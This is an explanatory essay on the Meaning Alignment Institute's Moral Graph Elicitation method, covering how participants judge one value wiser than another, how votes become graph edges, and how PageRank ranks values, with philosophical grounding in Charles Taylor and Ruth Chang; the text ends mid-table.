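# Judging which of two values is wiser in a given context

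## What is a participant asked when judging one value wiser than another?

Moral Graph Elicitation is a method for deciding what an AI system should take into account when it responds to people, based on the judgment of a large group of ordinary participants. A chatbot first interviews each participant about what matters in a difficult case. Participants then read short stories about people whose values changed, and answer whether those people became wiser. Software combines the answers into a network called the moral graph, whose arrows (edges) run from one value to another that participants broadly judge wiser in a given kind of situation. Any guidance the graph can offer an AI system therefore depends on what participants understand by the question of whether someone became wiser.

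The method comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the method and its first trial, on 500 Americans who matched the country by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI paid for the work through a program announced in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and the institute's team was among the ten winners, under the project's earlier name, Democratic Fine-Tuning. Lowe was a researcher at OpenAI for most of the project.

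Klingefjord and colleagues want to combine many people's values without averaging them. They reject voting for the most popular values, turning each value into a string of numbers and computing a mean, and searching for the values that the most diverse group of people approve of. One reason is that values depend on circumstances. A single person in a city needs different values from someone with a family of twelve, and an average loses the knowledge of which value is useful where. The other reason is that people's values change as they learn, so a middle value ignores whoever has learned most. The researchers write that to average is to choose "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They assume here that some people are further along than others, and that a group can tell who.

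### Values, cards and contexts

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person attends to in a kind of choice because attending to them is part of living well, and not only as a means to something else. This is narrower than ordinary usage, in which a value can be a single word ("freedom", "family") or a political stance. For example, when picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you might check that it is open and consider whether it is quiet enough for the closeness you hope for. Only the closeness belongs to a value, because the opening hours matter just as a means to having the meal.

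Before the AI project, Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, used three cases to distinguish holding a value from attending to something only as a means. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing. An employee speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. A third person decides to be more honest with friends and finds that the friendships deepen. The driver and the employee each want one outcome and would happily let a machine secure it for them. But a person who values honesty with friends would not want a clone to be honest in her place. Edelman proposes this as a test to use in interviews, along with a question about reasons. People who attend to something only as a means tend to give a few reasons that all point to one result, while people who hold a value give scattered reasons and sense that there are more to find.

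A values card is the written form of one value. It has a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to, which holds most of the value's content. "Honesty", for instance, became several cards. One person who wants to be honest attends to the doubts that her methods leave about a claim. Another attends to phrasings that a listener could misread, and another to bodily sensations of openness or constriction while speaking. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, which shares its title with the paper, Klingefjord (2024) advised the audience to ignore the card's title and summary, which a language model writes, and to read the list. This is harder than it sounds because a title like "Igniting Curiosity" is appealing in itself.

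The format also helps people move beyond slogans. When a participant opens with "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices she has made and what she attended to when making them. In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card.

The last part of the question is the context, a short description of the morally relevant side of a situation, such as "when advising someone in distress" or "when motivation is an issue". A language model drafts the contexts from the cases under discussion. The trial had three cases, each a message someone might send to ChatGPT: a Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a 10-year-old who refuses to do homework, and a user wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters carried. A context is broader than a case. For example, "when motivation is an issue" fits both the homework dispute and a bored employee.

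### The definition of "wiser"

Klingefjord and colleagues define value A as wiser than value B for a person in a given context if, once the person has learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. They give two reasons why B might become unnecessary. A may clarify what was really important about B, an idea they take from the philosopher Charles Taylor, or A may balance B adequately with other important values, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A change from B to A that meets this definition is a wisdom upgrade.

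In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the post with which the Meaning Alignment Institute launched the project in August 2023, an edge between two values means that it is enough to consider the wiser one instead of both. This judgment applies only to the given context, so someone may have outgrown a value in raising children and still rely on it at work.

Balancing is easiest to see when two values conflict, as honesty and tact do when a friend shows you a bad manuscript. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that respect for the person you are talking to could explain when to put honesty first and when to put tact first. Someone who has learned to attend to that respect no longer has to weigh honesty against tact each time, because attending to it already includes that weighing.

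A person who simply lost interest in B would no longer feel a need for it, but that would not be an increase in wisdom. The definition excludes this case by requiring that B became unnecessary because A clarified or balanced it. However, it introduces those two reasons with "e.g.", so it does not settle what else might count.

Participants answer a question in everyday language. In August 2023, the plan was to have them decide whether another value was "more comprehensive" than their own. By the trial that autumn, they were judging whether a character in a story had become wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report of results, describes the answer as a proxy for comprehensiveness. Klingefjord and colleagues chose the word because they think "wisdom" gives most people the right intuitions. They concede that a participant may not mean by "wiser" what they mean,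 and that the stories only make a shared meaning more likely. The method observes only the wisdom judgment, which is one participant's answer to whether the person in the story became wiser, and not the wisdom upgrade that the definition describes.

### From discipline to curiosity

The fullest published example comes from the homework case. The parent writes that the boy spends all his time at the computer, and asks how to make him behave. The context is "when motivation is an issue", and the participant sees two cards.

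| | Inspiring Discipline | Igniting Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | ChatGPT should inspire discipline and instill it | ChatGPT should try to spark real curiosity in the user, and help the user spark it in others |
| Things to attend to | Examples of discipline that could inspire the user; role models who embody it; strategies for instilling it; the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings | Moments when the user's eyes light up; signs of real curiosity; chances to guide the user towards his or her passions |

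The cards come with a transition story, a short first-person account, written by a language model, of someone who moves from one value to the other. The narrator used to think that discipline was the key to success, and stuck to routines, followed role models and pushed for achievement, but often ended up exhausted and uninspired. Then a casual chat with a friend turned to astronomy, which they both liked. The narrator came away full of questions and read for hours without having to force it. The narrator concludes that curiosity can lead to the same personal growth in a way that is more enjoyable and easier to sustain.

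The participant then says whether this person became wiser by moving from the first value to the second, answering yes, no or not sure. Each participant judges three such stories, which the software picks because they are close to the value on the participant's own card.

Participants broadly answered yes to this one. Klingefjord and colleagues count it as a wisdom upgrade because both values aim at the same good, a sense of achievement, and curiosity reaches it more effectively. Someone who moved from discipline to curiosity would probably feel that the change had clarified what mattered all along. The story matches the definition because the narrator didn't need force or discipline while driven by curiosity.

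They contrast this with a move from "Igniting Curiosity" to a third value from the same case, "Fostering a healthy family environment". Participants saw neither as better. Both are important in their own way, and no obvious balancing value tells a parent when each applies. A parent who moved from one to the other would be deciding that a different fundamental good matters, without correcting or completing the old value. The method is supposed to leave this kind of shift in focus out of the graph.

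How well the answers separate the two kinds of change depends on the options offered. The paper describes three, while the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report lists four: an increase in wisdom, a decrease in wisdom, a turn to an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure. A shift in focus fits naturally under the parallel-concern option. Without that option, a participant who thinks the narrator merely turned to something else has to answer no (or not sure), just like one who thinks the narrator became more foolish.

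Whether replacing one value with another is an upgrade or a shift in focus depends on what the old value was for. If the point of discipline is a sense of achievement, curiosity can serve the same purpose. But many parents care about discipline because some work is dull and a child has to learn to do it anyway. Curiosity doesn't address that concern, so for those parents the same change would be a shift in focus or a loss. The discipline card lists achievement but not dull work, which biases participants towards answering yes before they read the story.

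The example also requires participants to relate three parties connected only by the context. The narrator took up astronomy after talking with a friend, the cards describe what ChatGPT should do, and the person who needs advice is the parent of a boy who will not do his homework, though his hours at the computer suggest he may already be curious. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the best value for a language model may sometimes differ from the best one for a human, for instance in therapy.

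### Preferred, popular, general, wiser

A participant can easily confuse "Which value is wiser?" with three other questions: which value she prefers, which is more widely held, and which is more general. Suppose the participant is a swimming coach who has got up at five to train for twenty years. Asked which of the two cards she prefers, she would pick discipline, because it has shaped her whole life. She might guess that most parents hold it too. She would probably find it odd to be asked which card is more general, because both are quite specific. She could still say that the narrator became wiser, since that particular person had been working hard to no purpose and found something that worked better.

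The designers most wanted to avoid asking about preference. The Meaning Alignment Institute stresses that participants do not say whether they like the second value more. The launch post adds that the wisest response need not be the one each person would prefer, or the one that gives their group power. Edelman and colleagues also object to preferences on theoretical grounds. A preference ordering records that someone ranks A above B but not why. They argue that this makes learning look the same as arbitrary change, so a person whose wish for real connection has decayed into compulsive scrolling appears simply to want to scroll.

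A less obvious risk is that a statement can win because it is too broad for anyone to object to. Klingefjord and colleagues cite an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them. One result was "The AI should always do the right thing", which covers both discipline and curiosity but doesn't help anyone choose between them. The arrows in a moral graph should lead to more comprehensive values, Chang's term for values that include two others and settle how they weigh against each other. A comprehensive value has to keep the concerns of the values beneath it and specify when each comes first, whereas a general value drops their detail.

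Participants judging wisdom compare two values, whereas a popularity count records how many people hold each one. The results can differ. In the American trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute found many instances in which a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different values but both judged some third value wiser than their own. A tally of first choices would have missed this agreement. The method still counts participants' answers, since an edge appears in the graph only when enough of them agree on its direction. It also can't distinguish a participant who says curiosity is wiser than discipline because she likes it better from one who has thought hard about what discipline was for.

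## How do single judgments become a graph and a ranking?

Each participant who finished the 2023 trial provided one values card and answers about three transition stories. Turning these into guidance for a chatbot requires deciding which cards express the same value, which pairs of values to ask people about, how much agreement is needed to add an edge to the graph, and how to pick a winner in each context. Only the rule for agreement looks like an ordinary vote, but all of these decisions affect the result.

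### Merging cards and choosing pairs

People who care about the same thing rarely word it the same way, so Klingefjord and colleagues first merge cards that express the same value. The software compares each new card with a common pool of existing ones, and a language model decides whether any of them match. Two cards match only if someone following one would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other, and if both writers would regard any difference as an oversight. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. The trial ended with 85 values for 500 people, or about six people per value, and 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

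The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, far too many to ask about. GPT-4, the language model behind the trial, narrows them down by grouping values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another. It then notes what two values in a group are both about, what the move from one to the other clarified, and how the things to attend to carry over. The transition story is based on these notes. Participants judge only the pairs GPT-4 proposes, so a missing arrow between two values may mean that people disagreed about them or that nobody was asked.

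The software matches stories to a participant's own card by turning cards into lists of numbers and comparing them. Participants therefore get questions about matters they have just been thinking about, but the votes are spread unevenly, because pairs close to a popular value get more readers than pairs far from one. A participant may hold neither of the values she is comparing, since the values in the stories come from other participants' cards.

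### How much agreement makes an edge?

Klingefjord and colleagues write that an edge appears if a majority of participants agree that one value is wiser than the other in the context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the same trial describes a stricter rule. Most participants must agree on which value is wiser, no "substantial minority" may think the edge points the opposite way, and the answers must have low entropy.

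Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is. If a share p of the participants gives a certain answer, that answer contributes p × log₂(1/p), and the entropy is the sum over all the answers:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

The result is in bits. It is zero when everyone answers alike, and it peaks when all answers are equally common. With the four options in the October report, the maximum is 2 bits. Suppose that 20 people judge each of three pairs:

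| Pair | Wiser | Less wise | Parallel concern | Unsure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear upgrade | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.02 bits |
| Lukewarm upgrade | 11 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.62 bits |
| Shift in focus | 3 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 0.88 bits |

The clear upgrade passes every test. The lukewarm upgrade has a 55% majority, and only one person would reverse the arrow, so the simple rule accepts it. An entropy limit of, say, 1.5 bits would reject it, because eight people thought the narrator had merely turned to something else or did not know what to think.

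Low entropy alone isn't enough, though. Participants agree most strongly about the shift in focus, and nobody wants to reverse its arrow, but they agree that the narrator did not become wiser. Only the majority requirement keeps this pair out of the graph.

In a footnote, the Meaning Alignment Institute says there are three tests but lists only two, direction and entropy. The missing one could be the majority requirement or a minimum number of votes, since the institute counts only pairs with "enough voter data". It does not say how large a minority is substantial or how much entropy is too much, so readers cannot tell from the published descriptions alone whether 11 votes out of 20 make an edge. The institute refers readers to the code for details, and OpenAI has a public repository with the code of the projects it funded, including this one.

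With the paper's three answer options instead of four, the maximum entropy is 1.58 bits, so a limit of 1.5 bits would reject almost nothing.

### The graph from the trial

Klingefjord and colleagues report 100 edges among the 85 values, and report leaving out a contested comparison about 4% of the time. In the October report, 71 potential edges had enough votes, and the institute dropped 2 of them because participants disagreed about which value was wiser, leaving at most 69. Perhaps the later count includes the same pair in two contexts as two edges, or includes pairs with fewer votes, but neither publication explains the difference.

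Open conflict is rare in both counts, but the counts cover only pairs that GPT-4 had already picked as likely upgrades. Participants also judged those pairs through stories written to make the upgrade plausible. Few readers of such a story will answer that the narrator became more foolish, even if many are unconvinced.

Each edge is based on few votes. Five hundred people with three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes, or 15 per edge if every vote fell on a pair that became an edge. Some votes fell on other pairs, so the real average must be lower, and some edges must have well below the average. If 11 of 15 people (73%) answered yes, the usual 95% confidence interval for agreement in the population would run from about 48% to 89%. A second sample of the same size could easily fail to reproduce such an edge. More participants would narrow the interval, but they would make the verdicts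 more accurate only if participants judge better than chance.

*Accounting for Context* (2026), a formal study of how to combine people's moral judgments, gives a reason to keep judgments on a pair of values separate by context, even though pooling them would give more votes per edge. It proves that a broad class of pooling methods violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a group to rank one option above another whenever every member does. The study treats this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data.

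The same thing could happen to wisdom judgments. Imagine two moves away from discipline, one to curiosity and one to family harmony, which participants judge in two contexts:

| Share who answer "wiser" | Move to curiosity | Move to family harmony |
|---|---|---|
| When motivation is an issue | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| When a child is in distress | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Both contexts pooled | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

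Curiosity does better in each context but much worse overall, because most people judged it in the context where neither option impressed them. The moral graph avoids this problem by attaching a context to every edge, but doing so divides the 1,500 votes into still smaller groups.

### Loops

Edges can also form a loop. For example, participants may judge curiosity wiser than discipline, family harmony wiser than curiosity, and discipline wiser than family harmony, so that none of the three is the wisest. The Meaning Alignment Institute doesn't create edges that would form loops. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small loop in the trial and ignored its edges when they aggregated the graph.

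They expect loops to mark questions that are really about power, where one side wins only if the other loses. For these they suggest separate, personalized models or an ordinary vote. But a loop can appear without any power struggle, and even if every single participant is consistent. Suppose three parents rank the values from least to most wise:

- Ann: discipline, curiosity, family harmony
- Ben: curiosity, family harmony, discipline
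- Cat: family harmony, discipline, curiosity

Ann and Cat think curiosity is wiser than discipline, Ann and Ben think family harmony is wiser than curiosity, and Ben and Cat think discipline is wiser than family harmony. Two of the three people support each arrow in the graph, but together the arrows form a loop. This is the Condorcet paradox, known in voting theory since the 18th century.

A strict test for direction gives some protection against such loops. A consistent person can agree with at most two of the three arrows in a loop, so if everyone judges all three pairs, the arrows cannot all have more than two-thirds support. But in the trial, different people judged different pairs, so this guarantee does not apply.

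Klingefjord and colleagues cite the single cycle as a sign that Americans built a coherent graph. This is weak evidence because the graph is so sparse. Placing 100 arrows at random among 85 values would produce about one loop of three or four steps on average, or about three such loops if the arrows stayed within the trial's three cases and were divided evenly among them. The difference between one loop and three could easily be luck. The proposed pairs may also have prevented loops. If GPT-4's stories tend to run in a consistent direction, say from stricter values to gentler ones, participants who answer yes to everything will produce a graph with no loops.

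### From edges to winners

To find the winning value in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm that Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues at Stanford developed for ranking web pages. A web page gets a high score if pages with high scores link to it. In a moral graph, each value likewise passes its score along its arrows to the values that participants judged wiser. The score of a value v is

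score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/out(u)

where N is the number of values, the sum runs over every value u with an arrow to v, and out(u) is the number of arrows that leave u. The damping factor d sets how much of the score travels along arrows. The rest spreads evenly over all values, as if a reader who was following the arrows sometimes jumped to a random place. According to a course by the database company Neo4j, the default of 0.85 works well for most graphs. A value with no outgoing arrows usually spreads the whole of its score evenly.

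The October report describes a chain of values that can serve as an example. ChatGPT often answers hard questions with a bulleted list of viewpoints. Participants thought it wiser to help people find mentors or explore the options, and wiser still to help them think critically about the perspectives. Reduce this to three values, Viewpoints → Mentors → Critical Thinking, and let t stand for the amount that every value receives regardless of arrows. Then

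- Viewpoints gets t
- Mentors gets t + 0.85 × t = 1.85t
- Critical Thinking gets t + 0.85 × 1.85t ≈ 2.57t

The scores have to add up to 1, so t is about 0.18. Viewpoints ends up with 0.18, Mentors with 0.34 and Critical Thinking with 0.47. Mentors and Critical Thinking each have one incoming arrow, so they would tie if you only counted arrows. Critical Thinking ranks higher under PageRank because its arrow comes from Mentors, which has an incoming arrow of its own.

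Suppose ten people backed the arrow from Viewpoints to Mentors, and only two backed the arrow from Mentors to Critical Thinking. Under the standard way of including weights, Critical Thinking still wins with the same score of 0.47, because each value divides its score among its outgoing arrows in proportion to their votes. Mentors has just one outgoing arrow, so that arrow carries the full amount however many people voted for it. The only safeguard is the minimum number of votes required for an arrow, which neither publication states.

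Weights do matter when arrows branch. Suppose participants also judged a fourth value, Articulation (helping users to put their own understanding into words), wiser than Mentors, with eight votes against two for Critical Thinking:

| Value | Arrows count equally | Arrows weighted by votes |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoints | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mentors | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Critical Thinking | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Articulation | 0.28 | 0.35 |

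When arrows are weighted by votes, Articulation ranks first. Without weights, Mentors ranks first, even though participants judged two other values wiser, because the algorithm divides Mentors' score between those two. In this small graph, that happens at every damping factor strictly between 0 and 1. So the ranking can contradict the judgments that went into it. Klingefjord and colleagues do not say whether their software weights arrows by votes, and in a graph with branches, the weighting can change which value ranks first.

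Loops also distort the scores. As Neo4j explains, score that enters a loop keeps circulating instead of reaching the rest of the graph. In the three-value chain, adding an arrow from Critical Thinking back to Mentors gives those two values 95% of the total score. This is a good reason to remove loops before ranking, whatever caused them.

The method can use graph algorithms other than PageRank. When Edelman and colleagues restated it in 2025, they wrote only that "graph algorithms" identify the wisest values. One simple alternative would be to select every value that has incoming arrows but no outgoing ones. In the branching case, this would return both Critical Thinking and Articulation and leave the model to choose between them.

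Klingefjord and colleagues sketch how an AI system could learn from the top-ranked values. Software identifies the context of a conversation and retrieves the value with the highest score in that context. People or a language model then rate possible replies by the list on that value's card. When a conversation moves from a tough question to a user in distress, the context changes, and the value may change too.

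### Votes that nobody cast

PageRank lets judgments build on each other. If one participant thinks Mentors is wiser than Viewpoints, and another thinks Critical Thinking is wiser than Mentors, the first participant's vote also supports Critical Thinking, which she may never have seen. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a unique job. You could ask everyone to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone to refer you to the best person they know and then follow the referrals. The researchers expect referrals to find expertise that a direct vote would miss. They point to "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank order in the abortion case but fell slightly in direct votes.

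The Meaning Alignment Institute argued for such indirect votes in its August 2023 proposal. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, she is in effect saying that Betty is wise about this kind of situation. If Betty in turn thinks Carla's value is wiser than her own, "she ought to know", so it seems reasonable to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too.

The argument assumes that Betty lived by her value and then recognized a better one. In the trial, the people who judged Carla's value wiser than Betty's may have held neither. They read a story about an invented narrator and answered yes. Alice has no particular reason to defer to them, since she endorsed only Betty's value. The job analogy has the same weakness, because a referral is useful when the person making it knows the candidate.

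Counting votes this way assumes that if Mentors is wiser than Viewpoints, and Critical Thinking is wiser than Mentors, then Critical Thinking is wiser than Viewpoints (transitivity). The definition of "wiser" partly supports this, because the wiser value has to make the old one unnecessary. If Mentors covers everything that mattered about Viewpoints, and Critical Thinking covers everything that mattered about Mentors, then Critical Thinking should also cover everything that mattered about Viewpoints.

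But a concern can be lost over several steps, because GPT-4 identifies what two values have in common separately for each pair. Curiosity may replace discipline because both lead to a sense of achievement. Suppose participants also judge a third value, such as delight in the present moment, wiser than curiosity because both are about joy. Each step makes sense by itself, but a parent who went straight from discipline to delight would lose the achievement that discipline was for, and the arrows would still pass discipline's votes on to delight.

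Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, writing that it seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research. Their evidence is a survey they ran after the trial. It showed participants their own value next to two neighbors in the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, the researchers state the result more strongly, saying that 89% of the people whose value ranked lower endorsed the winning value over their own.

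These findings are different because you can think that your value has a fair place in a graph without agreeing that its neighbor is wiser, just as you can accept losing a fair election. And if the survey compared only neighbors, it tested whether people accept a single arrow that others had voted for, not whether two arrows in a row imply a third from the first value to the last. The stronger result would be evidence about transitivity if many of the winning values were two or more arrows away, but the researchers do not report the distances. A direct test would be easy to run. One could take chains in which participants agreed on both arrows, write a story that goes straight from the bottom value to the top one, and ask new participants whether the narrator became wiser.

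### How far up the graph to climb

In its August 2023 proposal, the Meaning Alignment Institute expected that counting indirect votes would involve a trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom. The most legitimate output would count only direct support, meaning the values that people put on their own cards, picked out as wise from other people's, or judged more comprehensive than others. A more ambitious output would follow the arrows upward, along what the institute calls a "wisdom gradient". A setting, h, would control how far votes travel. At a low setting, Alice's vote would stop at Betty's value, and at a higher one it would continue to Carla's. The ideal setting would produce a model that is wiser than most users would expect or vote for, but whose behavior still seems grounded in what they contributed.

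The damping factor in PageRank also reduces the influence of distant votes, but it does not limit how far they travel. At 0.85, a vote keeps 85% of its force after one arrow, 72% after two and 44% after five, if the path never branches. Lowering the factor to 0.5 brings the scores of the three values in the chain closer together, at 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41, but Critical Thinking still ranks first. Only a hard limit like h could make the software stop at Mentors because the evidence for going further is too weak. Small errors can also add up over a long chain, so the choice of limit matters more as the graph grows. The survey from the trial supports at most one step, and any setting beyond that relies on judgments that participants have not made.

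## What would make a change of values an improvement?

Participants who answer yes to a transition story may have recognized that the narrator learned something, or they may just share the narrator's new taste. These differ only if a change of values can be an improvement regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Klingefjord and colleagues think a move from one value to another can be justified locally, by what it corrects in the old value, and they do not try to derive the improvement from an ultimate principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative or a rule to maximize pleasure. To explain how local justification works, they rely on the philosophers Charles Taylor, who describes how people correct errors in what they care about, and Ruth Chang, who describes how one value can settle a conflict between others.

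### Arguing from what someone already accepts

Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), attributes the common belief that reason can't settle moral disputes to a mistaken picture of what a moral argument has to do. Disputes like the one over abortion can seem to support this belief, because each side starts from something it finds self-evident and neither moves.

On that picture, which Taylor calls the apodeictic model, an argument must start from premises that everyone has to accept and prove the right answer from them. People who hold it ask for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must acknowledge and that are enough to settle the dispute. In a deep dispute, no consideration meets both conditions, because one side denies any that would settle it.

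Taylor's alternative starts from what the other person already accepts. He calls it ad hominem, meaning "addressed to the person", not a personal attack. His extreme example is arguing with a Nazi. The Nazis never openly rejected the ban on killing people. They claimed that their victims were not really human, had committed terrible crimes or were a mortal danger to others. Only someone who accepts some version of the ban needs such excuses, so a critic can attack the excuses without first proving that murder is wrong.

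People's acceptance of something doesn't make it right. John Stuart Mill is notorious for arguing that happiness is desirable because people desire it. Taylor avoids this mistake by distinguishing ordinary wants from strong evaluations. If you stop wanting a strawberry ice cream after lunch, you no longer have a reason to eat it, but if you stopped caring about other people's suffering, you would have become callous. *Morality, Identity, and Historical Explanation* (Calhoun, 1991) quotes Taylor's book *Sources of the Self*, which says that strong evaluations "stand independent" of our desires and offer standards for judging them. So even an irresistible craving doesn't show that a smoker should smoke. Suppose instead that all of a person's strong evaluations depend on some good, once the person has cleared up their confusions about them. Showing this would prove much more, because the person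 could not think clearly about their own life and still deny that the good matters.

Strong evaluation makes it possible to be wrong about values. If choosing between discipline and curiosity were like choosing between flavors of ice cream, a parent could switch from one to the other, but neither choice could be a mistake.

### Better than the last position

In *Sources of the Self*, Taylor describes practical reason as "a reasoning in transitions". Its aim is to show that moving from position X to position Y improves a person's understanding, which he calls an epistemic gain. Y does not have to be the final truth, and another position may later replace it.

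Taylor takes much of this from MacIntyre's *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977). An epistemological crisis happens when someone's understanding of their own situation collapses. For example, a man believes his colleagues value him highly, and then his employer suddenly fires him. Hamlet faces a worse crisis when he returns to the Danish court. According to MacIntyre, a person recovers from such a crisis by finding a new narrative, which has to explain both why the old beliefs made sense and how they could have been so misleading.

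Taylor adds that there must be a convincing account of why moving from X to Y is a gain, and no equally plausible account of why moving from Y back to X would be one.

For Taylor, such an argument gives people who hold X a reason to reconsider, but it need not give one to anyone who starts from a third position. The moral graph can apply the result to those people too. Suppose participants agree that curiosity is wiser than discipline. On Taylor's account, this gives a parent who lives by discipline a reason to reconsider, but not a parent who lives by family harmony. PageRank still passes discipline's score on to curiosity. If that puts curiosity first in the context, a model that follows the graph will use it with both parents, even if nobody compared curiosity with family harmony.

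### Three ways to show a gain

Taylor distinguishes three kinds of transition argument. They differ in how much the two sides have to share at the start.

**A new position can explain the old one's failures.** Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves without a mover. But a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon, and Renaissance philosophers in Padua looked in vain for whatever kept pushing it. Theories of inertia dropped the assumption that continued motion needs a cause. They predicted motion better and explained why the Aristotelians had struggled for so long. The Aristotelians could see the strength of this argument because they already knew they had a problem.

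**A new position can succeed in a way that the old one can't explain.** Before Galileo, understanding nature meant grasping its meaningful order and finding one's proper place in it. Modern scientists seek something closer to a mechanic's understanding of an engine. Taylor thinks that if the two sides had debated before either had any results, neither could have won, because each could have dismissed the other's standard of success. But the older science implied that practical tinkering would never lead to exact and general knowledge. When it did, defenders of the old view could not call this irrelevant, because people everywhere recognize that getting things done takes some kind of understanding.

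Taylor sees a moral parallel in the public torture and execution of a parricide in the mid-18th century. People at the time cared about pain, but they thought that a horrible crime had disturbed an order embracing both society and the cosmos, and that only a horrible punishment could restore it. Once people stopped believing in that order, it became rational to give more weight to their old concern about pain. Taylor grants that this was only one cause of the change, and that some of the others may have been sinister.

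**A change can be an improvement because of how it came about.** You walk into a classroom and seem to see a pink elephant. You rub your eyes, look carefully and conclude that it really is there. An elephant is very unlikely, but you trust the second look more than the first because you know looking carefully reduces mistakes. Similarly, Joe resents Anne, so he is unsure whether he loves her. When he realizes that love and resentment are compatible, he becomes confident that he does. In a moral case, Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he vaguely feels that, as the eldest, he deserves more than he gets. Once he puts this belief into words, he can't defend it and gives it up.

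Normally, we call a change an improvement because we have found that the new view is better. Joe and Pete reason in the opposite direction, trusting their new views because they know they reached them by clearing up a confusion. Taylor thinks this is the most common form of practical reasoning. A friend or a social worker can also reason this way with Pete, by offering him an interpretation of his feelings. If he accepts it, he has already made the change.

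The story about discipline and curiosity contains traces of all three arguments. The narrator's routines left them exhausted, which is a failure of the old value. They then read about astronomy for hours without forcing themselves, which is hard to explain if discipline is the key to success. In the notes behind the story, GPT-4 wrote that the narrator had wanted discipline for the sake of achievement and personal growth all along, which clears up a confusion about what discipline was for.

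### How one value can settle a conflict between others

In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) gives the example of a restaurant menu on which the grilled cheese is cheapest, the broccoli is healthiest and the steak tastes best. All things considered, you choose the broccoli. Chang asks what determines how much health should count against cost and taste, and proposes that a more comprehensive value includes all three as parts and fixes their relative importance.

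This is easiest to see when the comprehensive value has a name. In Chang's *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* (2004), a philosophy department must choose between Aye, who is quite original but knows little history, and Bea, who is unoriginal but has slightly more feeling for history. The department should hire Aye. Philosophical talent includes both originality and historical sensitivity, and in this case Aye's originality counts for more. Chang thinks the same holds for a marathon runner choosing between winning the race and saving a drowning stranger. The runner clearly has more reason to save the stranger, even though no familiar word covers both considerations. If a comprehensive value settles the hiring decision, anyone who thinks something else settles the runner's decision has to explain the difference.

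Chang considers two other explanations. The first is that values determine their own weights, as physical forces interact in a certain way simply because of what they are. She objects that a value's weight also depends on what matters in the situation. The second is that a principle or purpose determines the weights. But you can't use the purpose of hiring the best philosopher to weigh originality against historical knowledge unless you already have some idea of what makes a philosopher good.

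The conflict between honesty and tact over a friend's bad manuscript can show how this works in detail. Suppose the manuscript is a novel. The comprehensive value is respect for your friend:

| Situation | What respect asks you to consider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She will send it to publishers next month | She can still use the truth | Honesty counts for more, and tact affects only the wording |
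| It came out yesterday | She can no longer change it | Tact counts for more, so you dwell on what you liked |
| It came out yesterday, and she is planning a sequel | She can avoid repeating the same faults | Honesty counts for more again, at least about those faults |

No fixed weighting of honesty against tact would produce these answers. Respect explains why it matters whether your friend can still use the truth, so it can also guide you in a situation the table doesn't cover.

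Some combinations of values don't form a genuine comprehensive value, and Chang calls these "Frankenstein" values. Suppose you had to pick the best of three things, judging a corkscrew by its usefulness, an equation by its beauty and sea urchin sushi by its taste. You could declare that beauty counts ten times as much as the others, but that weighting would be arbitrary. With a genuine comprehensive value, you can get the weights wrong. If someone thinks that respect for your friend means putting tact first a month before she submits the novel, you can explain what they have overlooked.

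According to Chang, many comprehensive values have no name. Two secretaries in 1950 could agree that one boss behaved worse than another without having the concept of sexual harassment, which would have explained their judgment. Values cards suit such values quite well, because a card's list of things to attend to can describe a value that has no good title.

Chang admits she can't say what holds a comprehensive value together. She compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines where each piece goes, and calls the rest a mystery. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* (Okapal, 2010) challenges her arguments that such values do better than the rival explanations. The moral graph can still work despite this criticism, because it requires balancing values in only some conflicts, whereas Chang's view requires one behind almost every conflict that has a rational answer.

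Another part of Chang's account is a bigger problem for the method. She separates which values matter in a situation from how much each one counts. A professor who considers only his own enjoyment when talking to a student has failed to notice that the student's needs matter, which is a different mistake from giving them too little weight. In the trial, a language model drafted the contexts, and these largely settled what mattered before anyone judged a story. For example, "When motivation is an issue" directs attention to how the boy could want to do his homework, and away from whether he is unhappy at school.

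### One arrow for two relations

The definition of "wiser" accepts either Taylor's clarifying or Chang's balancing. But an edge in the data consists of only a context and two cards. It doesn't record which of the two happened, although they are very different:

| | Correcting an error (Taylor) | Balancing (Chang) |
|---|---|---|
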